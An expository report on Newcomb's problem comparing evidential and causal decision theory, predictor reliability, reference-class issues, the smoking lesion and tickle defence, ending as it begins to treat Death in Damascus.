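# What an Agent Should Believe About Her Own Outcomes in Newcomb-Style Predictor Games

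## Newcomb's problem and the two ways of valuing an act

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her acts will bring about. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and she keeps the contents. Some time earlier, a predictor examined her and forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this and knows that the predictor is usually right, but she does not know which forecast it made. Nothing she does now can change what is in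 the box.

The predictor's reliability, R, is the probability that it is right about a player, given the act that player takes. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, assumes that R is the same for players who take one box and players who take two, but allows that it could differ. R is conditional on the act because a predictor can be right about most players even when its forecasts provide no information about any of them. For example, if 95 of every 100 players take both boxes, a predictor that forecasts two-boxing for everyone is right 95% of the time, but it is right about every two-boxer and wrong about every one-boxer.

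Other parts of the story are not essential. David Lewis (1979) pointed out in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the forecast could also come during or after the choice, provided that the agent has no effect on it. Putting the money in the box ahead of time is just a vivid way to guarantee that she can't affect the forecast.

### States and causal hypotheses

An act is anything the agent can do at the moment of choice, and an act together with a state of the world determines an outcome. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the laws of probability. Decision theorists value an act by listing the states that affect its outcome, assigning a credence to each, and averaging the values of the outcomes, weighted by those credences.

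The choice of states needs care, as a standard example shows. A student deciding whether to study for an exam reasons that, whether she passes or fails, she would have had more fun without studying, so she should not study. This is a bad argument because studying makes her more likely to pass, so "I will pass" is not a state that holds or fails regardless of what she does. In his textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz traces the split between the two main theories of rational choice to different ways of fixing this mistake. States must be independent of acts, but independence can mean that the act is no evidence about the state, or that the act has no influence on it.

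Lewis fixed this by building the influence into the states themselves. A causal hypothesis (Lewis's term was "dependency hypothesis") is a full statement of how everything the agent cares about would turn out under each available act. For the student, "I would pass if I studied and fail if I didn't" is one causal hypothesis and "I would pass either way" is another. She cannot affect which hypothesis is true, so she chooses an act and gets the outcome that the true hypothesis assigns to it.

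Newcomb's problem has two causal hypotheses, which differ only in what the opaque box contains.

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing would bring | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing would bring | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The agent can rule out a further hypothesis, that one-boxing would bring her the million and two-boxing only the thousand. This would be true only if the contents of the box depended on what she does now, and she knows that they do not. One might expect the hypothesis to be included because most past players either one-boxed and got the million or two-boxed and got only the thousand.

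### The two formulas

Write A for an act, K for a causal hypothesis, Cr for the agent's credence, and V(A & K) for the value of doing A when K is true. Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights each hypothesis by its credence conditional on the act:

EDT value of A = the sum, over all K, of Cr(K | A) × V(A & K)

Causal decision theory (CDT) weights each hypothesis by its credence as it stands:

CDT value of A = the sum, over all K, of Cr(K) × V(A & K)

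Both quantities use the same payoffs and hypotheses, and they differ only in the condition "given A". In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981, first published in 1978), Gibbard and Harper call the evidential quantity "value", because it measures how welcome the news of the act would be, and the causal quantity "utility", because it measures how well the act serves the agent's ends.

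Let value be proportional to money, and let R be 0.9. If the agent's credences follow the predictor's reliability, then on the supposition that she one-boxes she is 0.9 confident that the million is there, and on the supposition that she two-boxes she is 0.1 confident of it. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, works through these very figures:

EDT value of one-boxing = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

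EDT value of two-boxing = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

By EDT she should take one box by a wide margin, and she should still do so if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. For any R, one-boxing has an EDT value of 1,000,000R and two-boxing has 1,001,000(1 − R) + 1,000R, which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000R. The first exceeds the second when 2,000,000R is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when R is greater than 0.5005.

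Lewis derived a more general form of this threshold that does not require the predictor to be equally reliable for both acts. Let r be the ratio of the small prize to the large one, here 0.001. The agent has one credence that the predictor is right given that she takes the thousand, and another that it is right given that she declines it. EDT favours declining exactly when the average of the two is above (1 + r)/2. The lazy predictor described earlier is right about all two-boxers and no one-boxers, so its average is 0.5, just below the threshold, as it should be.

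Lewis used the low threshold to argue that Newcomb's problem arises in ordinary life. If an accuracy of 0.5005 is enough, another person in the same predicament may serve as the predictor, because people who reason somewhat alike tend to choose somewhat alike. Two prisoners who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, then each face a Newcomb problem. Not everyone accepts that such cases have the right structure, and Neal disputes the prisoners' case in particular. But Neal agrees that the predictor needs no magical powers, and describes scenarios in which ordinary statistical patterns and present-day methods would make a predictor accurate enough. If that is right, only the version with near-perfect prediction can be dismissed as science fiction.

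For CDT the sums need a different input, the agent's plain credence that the million is in the box. Two letters help from here on. Let q be her act credence, meaning her credence, while she is still deliberating, that she will take a given act; in Newcomb's problem the act is one-boxing. Let p be her prediction credence, her credence that the predictor forecast that same act. Since the predictor fills the box only on a forecast of one-boxing, p is also her credence that the million is there. Then:

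CDT value of one-boxing = 1,000,000p

CDT value of two-boxing = 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever the values of p and R, even when R is 1. Lewis held that it is rational to take the thousand however reliable the process is.

R is conditional on the agent's act, so it differs from p, which also depends on q, her credence that she will one-box. If the figure for R applies to her, the laws of probability give p = qR + (1 − q)(1 − R). With R at 0.9, an agent sure that she will one-box has p = 0.9, one sure that she will two-box has p = 0.1, and one who is evenly torn has p = 0.5. Many economists would object to q because their standard framework assigns probabilities to states but not to acts. As Huttegger notes, EDT and Lewis's form of CDT depart from that framework by letting the agent have credences about her own acts.

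### Why the credences are unconditional

In a sentence Neal quotes, Lewis called it "essential" to calculate utility from the unconditional credences of dependency hypotheses, not from their credences conditional on the act. There is a technical reason for this and a philosophical one.

The technical reason is that the conditional version would be equivalent to evidential decision theory (EDT). Gallow explains why in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*. An act's evidential value is the same however one divides the possibilities into exclusive and exhaustive cases, provided each case is weighted by its credence given the act. Causal hypotheses are one such set of cases, so weighting them by Cr(K | A) returns exactly the EDT value, and the causal information they contain makes no difference to the result.

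The philosophical reason for two-boxing is that a choice should be valued for what it causes, not for what it is evidence of. In *Causal decision theory* (first printed in 1981), Lewis (1988) complained that the noncausal theory "commends an irrational policy of managing the news". One-boxing is excellent news because it is strong evidence of a million dollars. But an agent who one-boxes to get that evidence does not cause the million to be in the box, and she gives up a thousand dollars.

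The causal theorist drops "given A" but still takes account of what acts do, as the student example shows. Schwarz gives the student a value of 1 for studying and passing, −8 for studying and failing, 5 for passing without study and −2 for failing without it. She is 0.9 confident of passing if she studies and 0.2 confident if she does not, so EDT gives 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying. Now suppose we restate her beliefs as causal hypotheses, with credence 0.2 that she would pass either way, 0.7 that she would pass only if she studied, and 0.1 that she would fail either way. Using these credences as fixed, unconditional weights, the causal theorist gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 for studying and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6 for not studying. The totals agree because her evidence about passing comes entirely from the influence of studying, which is already included in the 0.7 credence.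 In Newcomb's problem the evidence has a different source, so the two theories give different totals.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces this approach to a 1972 letter to Lewis in which Robert Stalnaker suggested that the right weight is the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, then S would be the case." Gibbard and Harper developed the proposal. In Newcomb's problem, it gives the same numbers as Lewis's formula, because "if I were to take one box, the million would be there" is true exactly when the million is there.

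The two versions differ when there may be no fact about what an act would lead to. Gallow imagines someone who pays $100 for a $1 bet on a coin toss. If it is indeterminate how the coin would land, then neither "I would lose $99" nor "I would lose $100" is true. Both get credence 0, so the sum is 0, as though the bet would lose nothing. Lewis avoided this by having each causal hypothesis specify the chance that each act would give to each outcome. This indeterminacy does not arise in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty.

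The choice of conditional also explains why each side finds its own answer obvious. *Decision and Tenable Conditionals* (Fusco, 2024) quotes Lewis's diagnosis that one-boxers rely on indicative conditionals, such as "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", while two-boxers rely on counterfactual ones, such as "If I took only one box, I would be poorer by a thousand". Both conditionals can be true of the same agent at the same time.

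### Dominance, and where it gives out

One act dominates another when it does better in every state. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing in the table of causal hypotheses because it yields $1,000 more in each column. Two-boxing therefore comes out ahead however the columns are weighted, so a causal decision theorist can conclude that she should two-box without knowing p, even if she is confused about her own likely choice or has no settled view about the predictor's forecast.

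Schwarz illustrates the argument with a friend who helped to prepare the boxes, knows what is in them, and has agreed to signal which choice would leave you better off. She will signal "take both" whether the opaque box is empty or full, so you know her advice before she gives it. He also raises a puzzle for EDT, in which the predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays $100,000. Once a follower of EDT has seen inside, her choice is no longer evidence about what the box contains, and she will take both boxes. At R = 0.9, she therefore expects $101,000 if she sees the contents, and a net $800,000 if she pays and one-boxes without seeing them. EDT thus leads her to pay $100,000 to avoid learning something that bears directly on her choice.

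One-boxers reply that two-boxers usually go home with only a thousand dollars. Two-boxers answer that the one-boxers who won the million were lucky in the boxes they faced. Schwarz compares them to business-class passengers, who are richer than the people in economy, but not because they fly business. I doubt that these arguments will change either side's mind, but the question of belief does not require settling the dispute. Huttegger observes that the two theories agree about the epistemic setup. A causal decision theorist accepts that one-boxing is evidence of the million but denies that this is a reason to one-box. Both sides can therefore ask what an agent should believe about the box, and they could give the same answer.

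In Newcomb's problem, the answer does not affect which act CDT recommends. It can matter in games where no act dominates, such as the one in which a man must choose between two cities and Death is already waiting for him in one of them. There each act is better on one causal hypothesis and worse on the other, so CDT's ranking depends on the exact value of p, which changes with q.

### Credences about oneself

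The value of p is hard to determine partly because it is, in two separate ways, a belief about the agent herself.

A predictor's record describes a population, for example how many of the players who took one box it predicted correctly. The conditional credences in the EDT formula are one person's beliefs about one case. Neal uses one symbol for an outside observer's probabilities and another for the participant's. He then stipulates that nothing the participant knows should move her conditional credence away from R, whether it is that she lives in Paris, that she has a headache, or that she feels an initial pull towards one box. This is a strong condition, because she knows a great deal about herself that no table of past results takes into account. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists often call their probabilities subjective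 without saying how these relate to the objective ones. In his own definitions of EDT and CDT, the agent maximises according to her model of the population, which may be wrong.

The other respect concerns identity. A self-locating credence is a degree of belief about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world is like. Someone in a building with two identical windowless rooms may have a perfect floor plan and still not know which room she is in. An agent facing a predictor can be in the same position if the predictor works by running a copy of her through the same choice. Lewis called simulation the predictive process "par excellence", though he wrote as someone who knew he was the original, not the replica. If the original and the copy cannot tell which of them they are, the agent may have to divide her credence over which of several deciders she is. Her causal hypotheses will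 vary with the answer, because the copy's choice helps determine what goes into the box.

A predictor who relies on questionnaires and statistics creates no copies of anyone, so an agent can face the problem of evidence without the problem of identity. This report therefore discusses the predictor's record before it discusses copies.

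## From a predictor's record to a credence about oneself

An agent in Newcomb's problem learns how reliable the predictor is from its past performance. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, supposed that the predictor has often been right about the agent's own earlier choices and has never, to her knowledge, been wrong about them. It has also often been right about other people in the same situation, "many of whom are similar to you". This record leads her to believe that it is almost certainly right about the choice ahead of her. Other writers make this inference more quickly. *Two-boxing is irrational* moves in one sentence from the agent's knowledge that the predictor is nearly infallible to her very high credence that she will get the million if she one-boxes.

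The phrase "a reliable predictor" can stand for any of three claims.

- **Overall accuracy:** the predictor is right about most players.
- **Accuracy by act:** the predictor is right about a share R of the players who take one box, and about the same share of those who take two.
- **Personal accuracy:** given everything the agent knows, she should be R confident that the predictor is right about her if she takes one box, and R confident that it is right about her if she takes two.

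Only personal accuracy supplies the credences used in the EDT formula. Neal's requirements for a genuine Newcomb problem include both accuracy by act (condition (i)) and personal accuracy (condition (k)).

### Overall accuracy and accuracy by act

The lazy predictor that forecasts two-boxing for everyone is right about 95% of players if 95% of them two-box, but it is wrong about every one-boxer. An agent who knew how it worked would be certain that the opaque box was empty, whatever she chose. Under EDT, one-boxing would then be worth $0 and two-boxing $1,000, so EDT would recommend two-boxing, as CDT does.

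Levi (1978) based an objection on this gap in *Newcomb's many problems*, first printed in 1975. According to Neal, Levi took "highly accurate" to mean only overall accuracy. He concluded that the problem has no determinate solution, because EDT needs the predictor's accuracy for each act and the problem does not specify it.

Overall accuracy does put some limit on the error rate for each act. If 5 players in 100 take one box, a predictor that is wrong about 1 player in 100 is wrong about at most a fifth of the one-boxers, but a predictor that is wrong about 5 in 100 can be wrong about all of them. When players divide evenly, an overall accuracy of 95% guarantees at least 90% for each act. So an agent who hears only the overall figure also needs to know how players divide, and people can be badly wrong about that. Neal quotes Robert Stalnaker's recollection of first hearing the problem. Stalnaker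 thought it obvious that one should take both boxes, supposed that almost everyone would, and saw no mystery in a predictor that was right 90% of the time, since it "can safely predict that everyone will". He later recognised that he had been wrong about what people do.

Neal answers Levi by requiring accuracy by act, which measures the predictor's skill however many players choose each way. He gives much the same answer to Wolpert and Benford's *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), which argues that the recommendations to take one box and to take two presuppose different probabilistic relations between the choice and the prediction. Neal reads one of these relations as condition (i) and the other as making the prediction independent of the choice. He rejects the independent version because it leaves the predictor with no skill.

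A record can also contain too much. Accuracy by act measures how often the million was there among players who did a given act. One could also measure how often players took one box among those whose box held the million. Richard Jeffrey, in *Decision*, pointed out that an agent who adopts both kinds of figures as her conditional credences also fixes her credence about what she will do. Suppose that R is 0.9 and that 95% of the players with a full box took only that box. Then the odds that she one-boxes are (0.95 × 0.1) to (0.05 × 0.9), or about 2.1 to 1, so her act credence q is about 0.68 before she has finished deliberating. Jeffrey took this as a sign that Newcomb problems are badly posed as decision problems. Condition (k) avoids the difficulty because it fixes only the credences conditional on her acts. Her act credence can then change as she deliberates, and her credences about her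 act conditional on the box's contents change with it.

### How a predictor could achieve accuracy by act

Neal describes a predictor that sorts people into categories, using characteristics such as birthplace, height, education and brain volume, and learns how often people in each category take one box. It doesn't need to know what anyone is thinking. Almost every human trait varies between such categories, so we have no reason to expect one-boxing to be an exception.

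The predictor cannot simply forecast the more common act in each category, because it would then usually be more accurate about one act than the other. In one of Neal's examples, the population has two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Share of the group that takes one box | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Chance that the predictor forecasts one-boxing | 0.139 | 1 |

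If the predictor forecast two-boxing for all of group A and one-boxing for all of group B, it would be correct for 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. To equalize these rates, it forecasts one-boxing for a random 13.9% of group A, as in the last row. It is then correct for 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, the highest equal accuracy possible with these groups. Requiring equal accuracy can have odd results. If all the one-boxers belong to a tenth of the population and make up 40% of that tenth, the best policy that meets the requirement forecasts one-boxing for 94% of the tenth, although most of its members will take both boxes.

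To learn the one-boxing rates, the predictor has to deceive people. It tells a sample of them that they face a real Newcomb problem with a predictor of some stated accuracy, and observes what they do. If their behaviour would not allow that accuracy, it tries a lower figure on a new sample, and repeats this until the stated and achievable accuracies match. Neal grants that they might match only at 0.5, where EDT and CDT no longer conflict, but he thinks this unlikely.

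An experiment that the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported in 1992 gives this some support. They told 40 people that a program had analysed their answers to several dozen earlier questions and predicted their choice in a Newcomb problem with very small stakes. They said that 92% of those who took one box had found the prize in it, compared with 17% of those who took both, which implies an accuracy of 92% for one-boxers and 83% for two-boxers. The program did not exist, but 65% of the participants took one box. Afterwards, Shafir and Tversky found a simple rule based on the earlier answers that would have correctly predicted the choices of about 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. They chose and tested the rule on the same 40 people, so its true accuracy is probably lower, though 70% is well above 50.05%.

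### What the player should believe

Suppose the predictor uses the policy in the table, and a player knows all the figures in it and her own group. If she is in group B, she knows the predictor predicted she would take one box, so it is certain to be right about her if she takes one box and wrong if she takes two. If she is in group A, her credence that the million is there is 0.139 whatever she does. Condition (k) fails in both groups, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

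Neal finds the same flaw in a story meant to mock two-boxers, in which a philosophy student appears on a game show with an oracle who is right 99% of the time. The oracle asked her only whether she studies philosophy. The student knows that her fellow students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can work out before she chooses that her box is empty, and the oracle's 99% record is of no further use to her.

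Now suppose that she knows the figures but not her own group, as might happen if the groups depend on brain volume or on a gene. With no other evidence about herself, she is 0.2 confident that she is in group B. Given her group, her act and the forecast are independent, since neither influences the other. Her credence that she takes one box and that the predictor forecast it is therefore

(0.8 × 0.05 × 0.139) + (0.2 × 0.55 × 1) = 0.1156

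Her overall credence that she takes one box is (0.8 × 0.05) + (0.2 × 0.55) = 0.15. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.77, which is R. The same calculation for two-boxing also gives 0.77. Her act is evidence about her group, which is evidence about the forecast. If she supposes that she one-boxes, her credence that she is in group B rises from 0.2 to 0.73, and if she supposes that she two-boxes, it falls to 0.11.

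The same calculation gives both her credence and the predictor's accuracy in the population, so her credence is R whatever the figures in the table are. She does not need to know these figures, because if every set she considers possible gives R, her credence is R even when she is uncertain which set is correct.

In the remaining and most realistic case, she knows her group but not how people in it choose. Neal starts her with credence spread evenly over all possible one-boxing rates in each group. He then removes the combinations of rates that would not allow a predictor to reach R, and updates on her own act. With R at 0.7 and two groups of equal size, she ends up exactly 0.7 confident that the predictor is right about her, whichever group she is in and whichever act she chooses. By symmetry, if the groups differ only in their labels, members of each should be equally confident that the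 predictor is right about them. These credences must average to R, so each of them is R. The result holds even if she expects two-boxing to be more common, provided she expects it equally of every group.

When she can tell the groups apart, her credence moves away from R. If the groups make up 80% and 20% of the population, a member of the larger group should be 0.717 confident that the predictor is right about her, and a member of the smaller group 0.631. Different expectations about how each group behaves can have a larger effect. In the most extreme of Neal's examples, a member of the smaller group should be 0.769 confident that the predictor is right if she takes one box, but only 0.287 confident if she takes two.

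Even in that case, EDT still favours one-boxing. The two credences average 0.528, which is above Lewis's threshold of 0.5005, and the EDT values are $769,000 for one box and $714,000 for two. So an agent can have good reason to reject R as a description of herself and still have no reason, by EDT's standards, to change her choice.

### Private knowledge and the choice of comparison group

A player may know things about herself that the predictor does not, such as that she has read Nozick's paper. To model this, Neal adds a second division of the population, which the player knows about and the predictor ignores. In his example, R is again 0.7, the predictor's two groups are equal in size, and the second division puts 80% of each group into one subgroup and 20% into another. The player knows which subgroup she belongs to but has no idea how people in any subgroup choose. She should be about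 0.735 confident that the predictor is right about her if she is in the 80% subgroup, and about 0.562 confident if she is in the 20% subgroup.

The difference arises because the predictor's forecast depends on how often people in her whole category take one box. Her act is evidence of how people in her subgroup choose, so it is strong evidence about the category when the subgroup makes up most of it, and much weaker evidence when the subgroup makes up a fifth. If she knows that the split is 80 to 20 but not which subgroup is larger, her credence returns to 0.7, the weighted average 0.8 × 0.735 + 0.2 × 0.562.

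Statisticians call the general difficulty the reference-class problem. Each person belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and it is not obvious which frequency applies to her. The philosopher Ellery Eells distinguished the two extremes, beliefs about a randomly selected participant and beliefs about the particular person who is deciding. In Neal's model, the player uses everything she knows, so she does not have to choose a single group. Her credence differs from R only to the extent that her knowledge bears on how people like her choose and how well the predictor's categories capture those choices. A headache matters very little if she has no idea how headaches affect people's choices, unless she also knows that they are rare among players.

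Some private knowledge is more troublesome because it gives a player a reason to set R aside. While deliberating, she might think of an argument for two-boxing that seems clever and unusual to her, and conclude that a predictor who knows only her age and education could not have foreseen it. A player who decides to let a random device choose for her has a similar reason. The predictor can reduce this problem by keeping its categories secret, or by making them so narrow that people in her category often have the same "unusual" thought. A very high R also helps. She may easily believe she is an exception if the predictor is wrong about one person in ten, but this is much harder to believe if it is wrong about one in ten thousand.

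Neal's examples involve two or three categories and a player whose ignorance has a simple structure. They show that condition (k) can hold for someone with private knowledge, but not that it would hold for any actual person. Neal accepts this, and thinks that whether it would is an empirical question nobody is likely to settle. He also loosens both conditions so that the probabilities need only be close to R.

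### One prediction for everybody

Personal accuracy can even hold without accuracy by act. In what Neal calls the impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor makes a single forecast for the whole population. It uses a sample to estimate f, the share of people who would take one box. It fills everyone's opaque box if f is above one half and leaves them all empty if f is below. Each player learns that f is either R or 1 − R, for some stated R above one half, but not which. This predictor is right about everyone who does the more common act and wrong about everyone else, so condition (i) fails completely.

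Suppose that a player is evenly divided between the two values of f and regards herself as typical. Being typical means that, on the supposition that a share f of people take one box, her credence that she will take one box is also f. The box is full if f = R, so by Bayes' theorem her credence in a full box, given that she one-boxes, is

Cr(f = R | one-boxing) = (0.5 × R) / (0.5 × R + 0.5 × (1 − R)) = R

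If she two-boxes, her credence that the box is empty is

Cr(f = 1 − R | two-boxing) = (0.5 × R) / (0.5 × R + 0.5 × (1 − R)) = R

She therefore satisfies condition (k). An example with R = 0.8 shows that the credence is reasonable. There are two populations of 100 people, one with each value of f. In the first, 80 people take one box and find the million. In the second, 20 people take one box and find nothing. Of the 100 one-boxers, 80 find the million, as their credences suggest. But within each population the two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers, because either everyone's box contains the million or no one's does.

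The result depends on starting with even credences. Let R be 0.8 again, and take a player who shares Stalnaker's first impression and is 0.9 confident that most people take both boxes. Her credence in a full box, given that she one-boxes, is (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.31. Her credence in an empty box, given that she two-boxes, is about 0.97. The result also depends on her seeing herself as typical, which is harder to arrange here because there is only one category and she knows she is in it. Neal suggests recruiting from a population about which nobody has firm opinions, such as Canadians who bought a can of tomato soup in the past week.

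Her act is such strong evidence in this game because she has only two values of f to decide between. Usually a person's own choice is much weaker evidence about other people. Neal calculates its effect in a prisoner's dilemma between two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, with payoffs that match Newcomb's problem. Alice regards both of them as typical of some population and is unsure what share of it would cooperate. Neal represents her uncertainty by a Beta(a, a) distribution, which is roughly what she would believe after seeing 2a people in the same position, half of whom cooperated. Her own act then counts as one more observation. If she cooperates, her credence that Sue cooperates rises from 1/2 to (a + 1)/(2a + 1), an increase of 1/(4a + 2). If she defects, it falls by the same amount.

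With a = 1, which is equivalent to having seen two people choose, cooperating raises Alice's credence that Sue will cooperate from 0.5 to 0.667. With a = 10 it rises to 0.524, and with a = 100 to about 0.5025. EDT recommends cooperating if the increase is more than 0.0005, which holds as long as Alice's knowledge is equivalent to fewer than about 1,000 observations. If she knew the exact share of cooperators, and knew that each person chose independently, her own choice would give her no evidence about Sue's. Her similarity to other people is therefore evidence only to the extent that she is uncertain about what they do.

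### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

In all of these cases, the agent's act and the prediction are related because they share causes. The best-known simple example is the smoking lesion problem. A lesion tends to cause both smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. Susan enjoys smoking and would prefer to smoke whether or not she will get cancer. Neal knows of nobody who denies that she should smoke. Yet smoking is evidence of the lesion, so EDT seems to imply that she should abstain.

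The statistician R. A. Fisher took a hypothesis of this kind seriously in the 1950s, with a gene in place of the lesion. In Jeffrey's numerical example, people with the bad version of the gene smoke with probability 0.9 and get cancer with probability 0.2, while the figures for the good version are 0.5 and 0.01. A smoker who is 0.3 confident that she has the bad version should put her risk of cancer at 0.093 if she continues and 0.025 if she quits. Given the values Jeffrey assigns to the outcomes, quitting is better by 1.8 in expected value. But if she learns which version she has, her risk is the same whether she continues or quits, and continuing is better by 4.2 with the bad version and 4.96 with the good. Her act is then no longer evidence about cancer, and statisticians say that the gene "screens off" smoking from cancer.

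According to the tickle defence, which Eells developed in detail, Susan can have the bad news without a genetic test. If the lesion causes smoking by giving people a desire to smoke, and she can feel that desire (the "tickle"), then smoking gives her no further evidence of the lesion, and EDT recommends smoking. The same reasoning applies to a predictor that works from people's inclinations. An agent who can feel her own inclination already has the evidence that the predictor used, so her choice gives her no further evidence about the box. Condition (k) fails, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. *Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* reaches the related conclusion that, properly qualified, causal and epistemic decision theories disagree only about the standard Newcomb problem, and not about examples with common causes. This contrast is hard to maintain if the predictor uses categories,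 since the standard problem is then an example with common causes.

Neal finds the tickle defence "perhaps too clever" as an explanation of why people think Susan should smoke. His main objection is that a common cause could work through the rule by which a person decides, rather than through desires. The description of Newcomb's problem already fixes what the players want and what they believe about the set-up, so if some take one box and others take two, the difference must come from the rules they follow or from how well they apply them.

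Eells denied that a rational agent could believe this about herself. He argued that a common cause may affect her beliefs and desires, but that given those, rationality alone determines which rule she uses. Neal replies that this would require every player to be perfectly rational, not just to try to be. Perfectly rational players would all make the same choice, so predicting it would take no skill. Decades of argument about Newcomb's problem have also shown that careful people can persist in mistakes about decision theory, whichever side is wrong.

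Arif Ahmed, whose 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* defends EDT, has a different argument against the decision-rule route. If the lesion causes smoking, it also causes it in people who have never heard that smoking is evidence of a lesion. EDT and CDT give those people the same advice, so the lesion cannot be affecting them by making them follow one theory rather than the other. Neal accepts this for the usual version of the story but changes the version. In his, everybody wants to smoke, knows about the correlation, and knows that smoking does not cause cancer. If some people still smoke and others abstain, and the smokers get more cancer, the lesion must be affecting how they decide. An agent in this position feels no informative tickle before she decides.

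Ahmed himself says something close to this about the prisoner's dilemma. If Alice thinks that she and her partner share "a chancy mechanism of deliberation", then knowing her own beliefs, desires and passing inclinations does not tell her which decision the mechanism will produce. She can find that out only by deciding, and until then each possible decision remains evidence of what her partner does. This is consistent with what he says about the lesion, because a Newcomb problem or a prisoner's dilemma need not include uninformed people whose behaviour the mechanism must also explain. It also seems to be the better account of Newcomb's problem, where an agent may know everything about her desires and still not know what she will decide.

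It does not help an agent who already knows what she will conclude. Someone who has defended two-boxing for twenty years, and who knows how such people choose, has a different kind of tickle. If she took one box after all, she should suspect that the predictor had expected her to take two. This raises a difficulty for Neal's requirements, because he says that condition (k) must hold for people who follow the decision procedures the problem is supposed to test, and some of those people know which procedure they follow.

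### Learning the cause before choosing

If knowing the common cause would remove the evidence, should an agent who doesn't know it choose as though she did? Neal recounts an argument from John Pollock that she should. In Pollock's story, the predictor relies on a gene with a "one box" variant and a "two box" variant, and the agent can pay $500 for a test that shows which she has. Pollock says it is uncontroversial that once she knows her variant, she should take both boxes, whichever variant it is. He concludes that she should take both boxes without paying for the test.

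Ahmed replies that she faces different problems before and after the test, because her acts are symptoms of what is in the box only before it. If symptoms are relevant to choice, as EDT says, one-boxing may be rational before the test and two-boxing after it. Anyone who insists that the change makes no practical difference, on the grounds that her acts influence the box no more before the test than after it, is assuming that EDT is false.

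This seems right as an account of what she should believe. Her credence in the million should differ between the two acts before the test and be the same for both after it. Under EDT, she should then avoid the information even if it is free, as in Schwarz's puzzle about seeing inside the box. With R at 0.9 and equal credence in the two variants, she expects $900,000 if she one-boxes without the test, but only $501,000 on average if she takes the test and then both boxes. Pollock also gives $501,000 as the average for rational two-boxers if the variants are equally common. Neal objects that if rational players can expect that much from taking both boxes, they do not satisfy condition (k), and the story is not a Newcomb problem.

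Neal thinks the problem with EDT is clearest when the lesion affects people's decision rules. In that case, he says, EDT would apparently have the agent pay to learn whether she has the lesion and then smoke whatever the result, which he calls clearly irrational. He suspects that the same judgement doesn't persuade one-boxers about Newcomb's problem because no realistic predictor would rely on a single gene. The common causes would be many and obscure, and it is hard to imagine learning them all and seeing that two-boxing is better in every case.

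*Egan and Agents* offers a way to keep the EDT formula and still take both boxes. The agent identifies a feature that matters to her and is correlated with her acts but not influenced by them. She holds it fixed as a hypothesis, much as Pollock's test would fix the gene. If this shows that EDT would mislead her, she replaces her conditional credences in the formula with "fictive" ones that are equal for both acts. She uses these only to rank the acts, and her actual credence that the million is there can still be higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing.

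## Credence in causal hypotheses while deciding

A predictor's record can supply the conditional credences that EDT uses, but not p, the unconditional credence that CDT uses, because p depends partly on q, which can change while the agent deliberates.

### How p depends on q

The formula for p comes from the two ways in which the predictor can have forecast one-boxing. Either the agent will one-box and the predictor is right about her, which has credence q × R, or she will two-box and it is wrong about her, which has credence (1 − q) × (1 − R). Adding these gives

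p = Rq + (1 − R)(1 − q)

Collecting the terms in q gives p = (1 − R) + (2R − 1)q. At R = 0.9, p = 0.1 + 0.8q, so each rise of 0.1 in q raises p by 0.08. If the predictor is perfect (R = 1), p equals q, and if it is no better than a coin toss (R = 0.5), p stays at 0.5 whatever the agent expects to do. Her leanings change p only because they are evidence of what she is like, which the forecast depended on.

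The formula assumes that, throughout deliberation, her credence in a correct forecast stays at R given either act. Neal's condition (k) requires this, but proponents of the tickle defence would reject it. In the philosopher Brian Skyrms's model of their view, as Huttegger describes it, the gap between her two conditional credences in the million shrinks to zero as she becomes surer of what she will do. This makes little difference to p when q is close to 1, because p is then close to her credence in the million given one-boxing, and her credence given two-boxing has little effect. If she is nearly sure to one-box and still trusts the predictor about one-boxers, p is near 0.9 on either view.

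In Newcomb's problem, these changes in credence don't affect what CDT recommends. An agent who becomes more confident that she will one-box has good reason to become more confident that the opaque box contains $1 million, but two-boxing would still get her $1,000 more than one-boxing.

### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper gave the standard example in which changes in p do matter. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death will be in one particular city, chosen in advance using a highly reliable forecast of where the man will be. The man can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo, and he dies if he and Death are in the same city.

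In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, the man considers two causal hypotheses, that Death will be in Damascus and that Death will be in Aleppo. He believes he cannot influence which is true, but he would take his own presence in either city tomorrow as strong evidence that his appointment is there.

Let survival be worth 100, death 0, and let the trip to Aleppo cost 10. Let q be his credence that he will stay in Damascus and p his credence that Death's forecast was Damascus. He survives in Aleppo if Death is in Damascus, and survives in Damascus if Death is in Aleppo. Writing U for the CDT value of an act:

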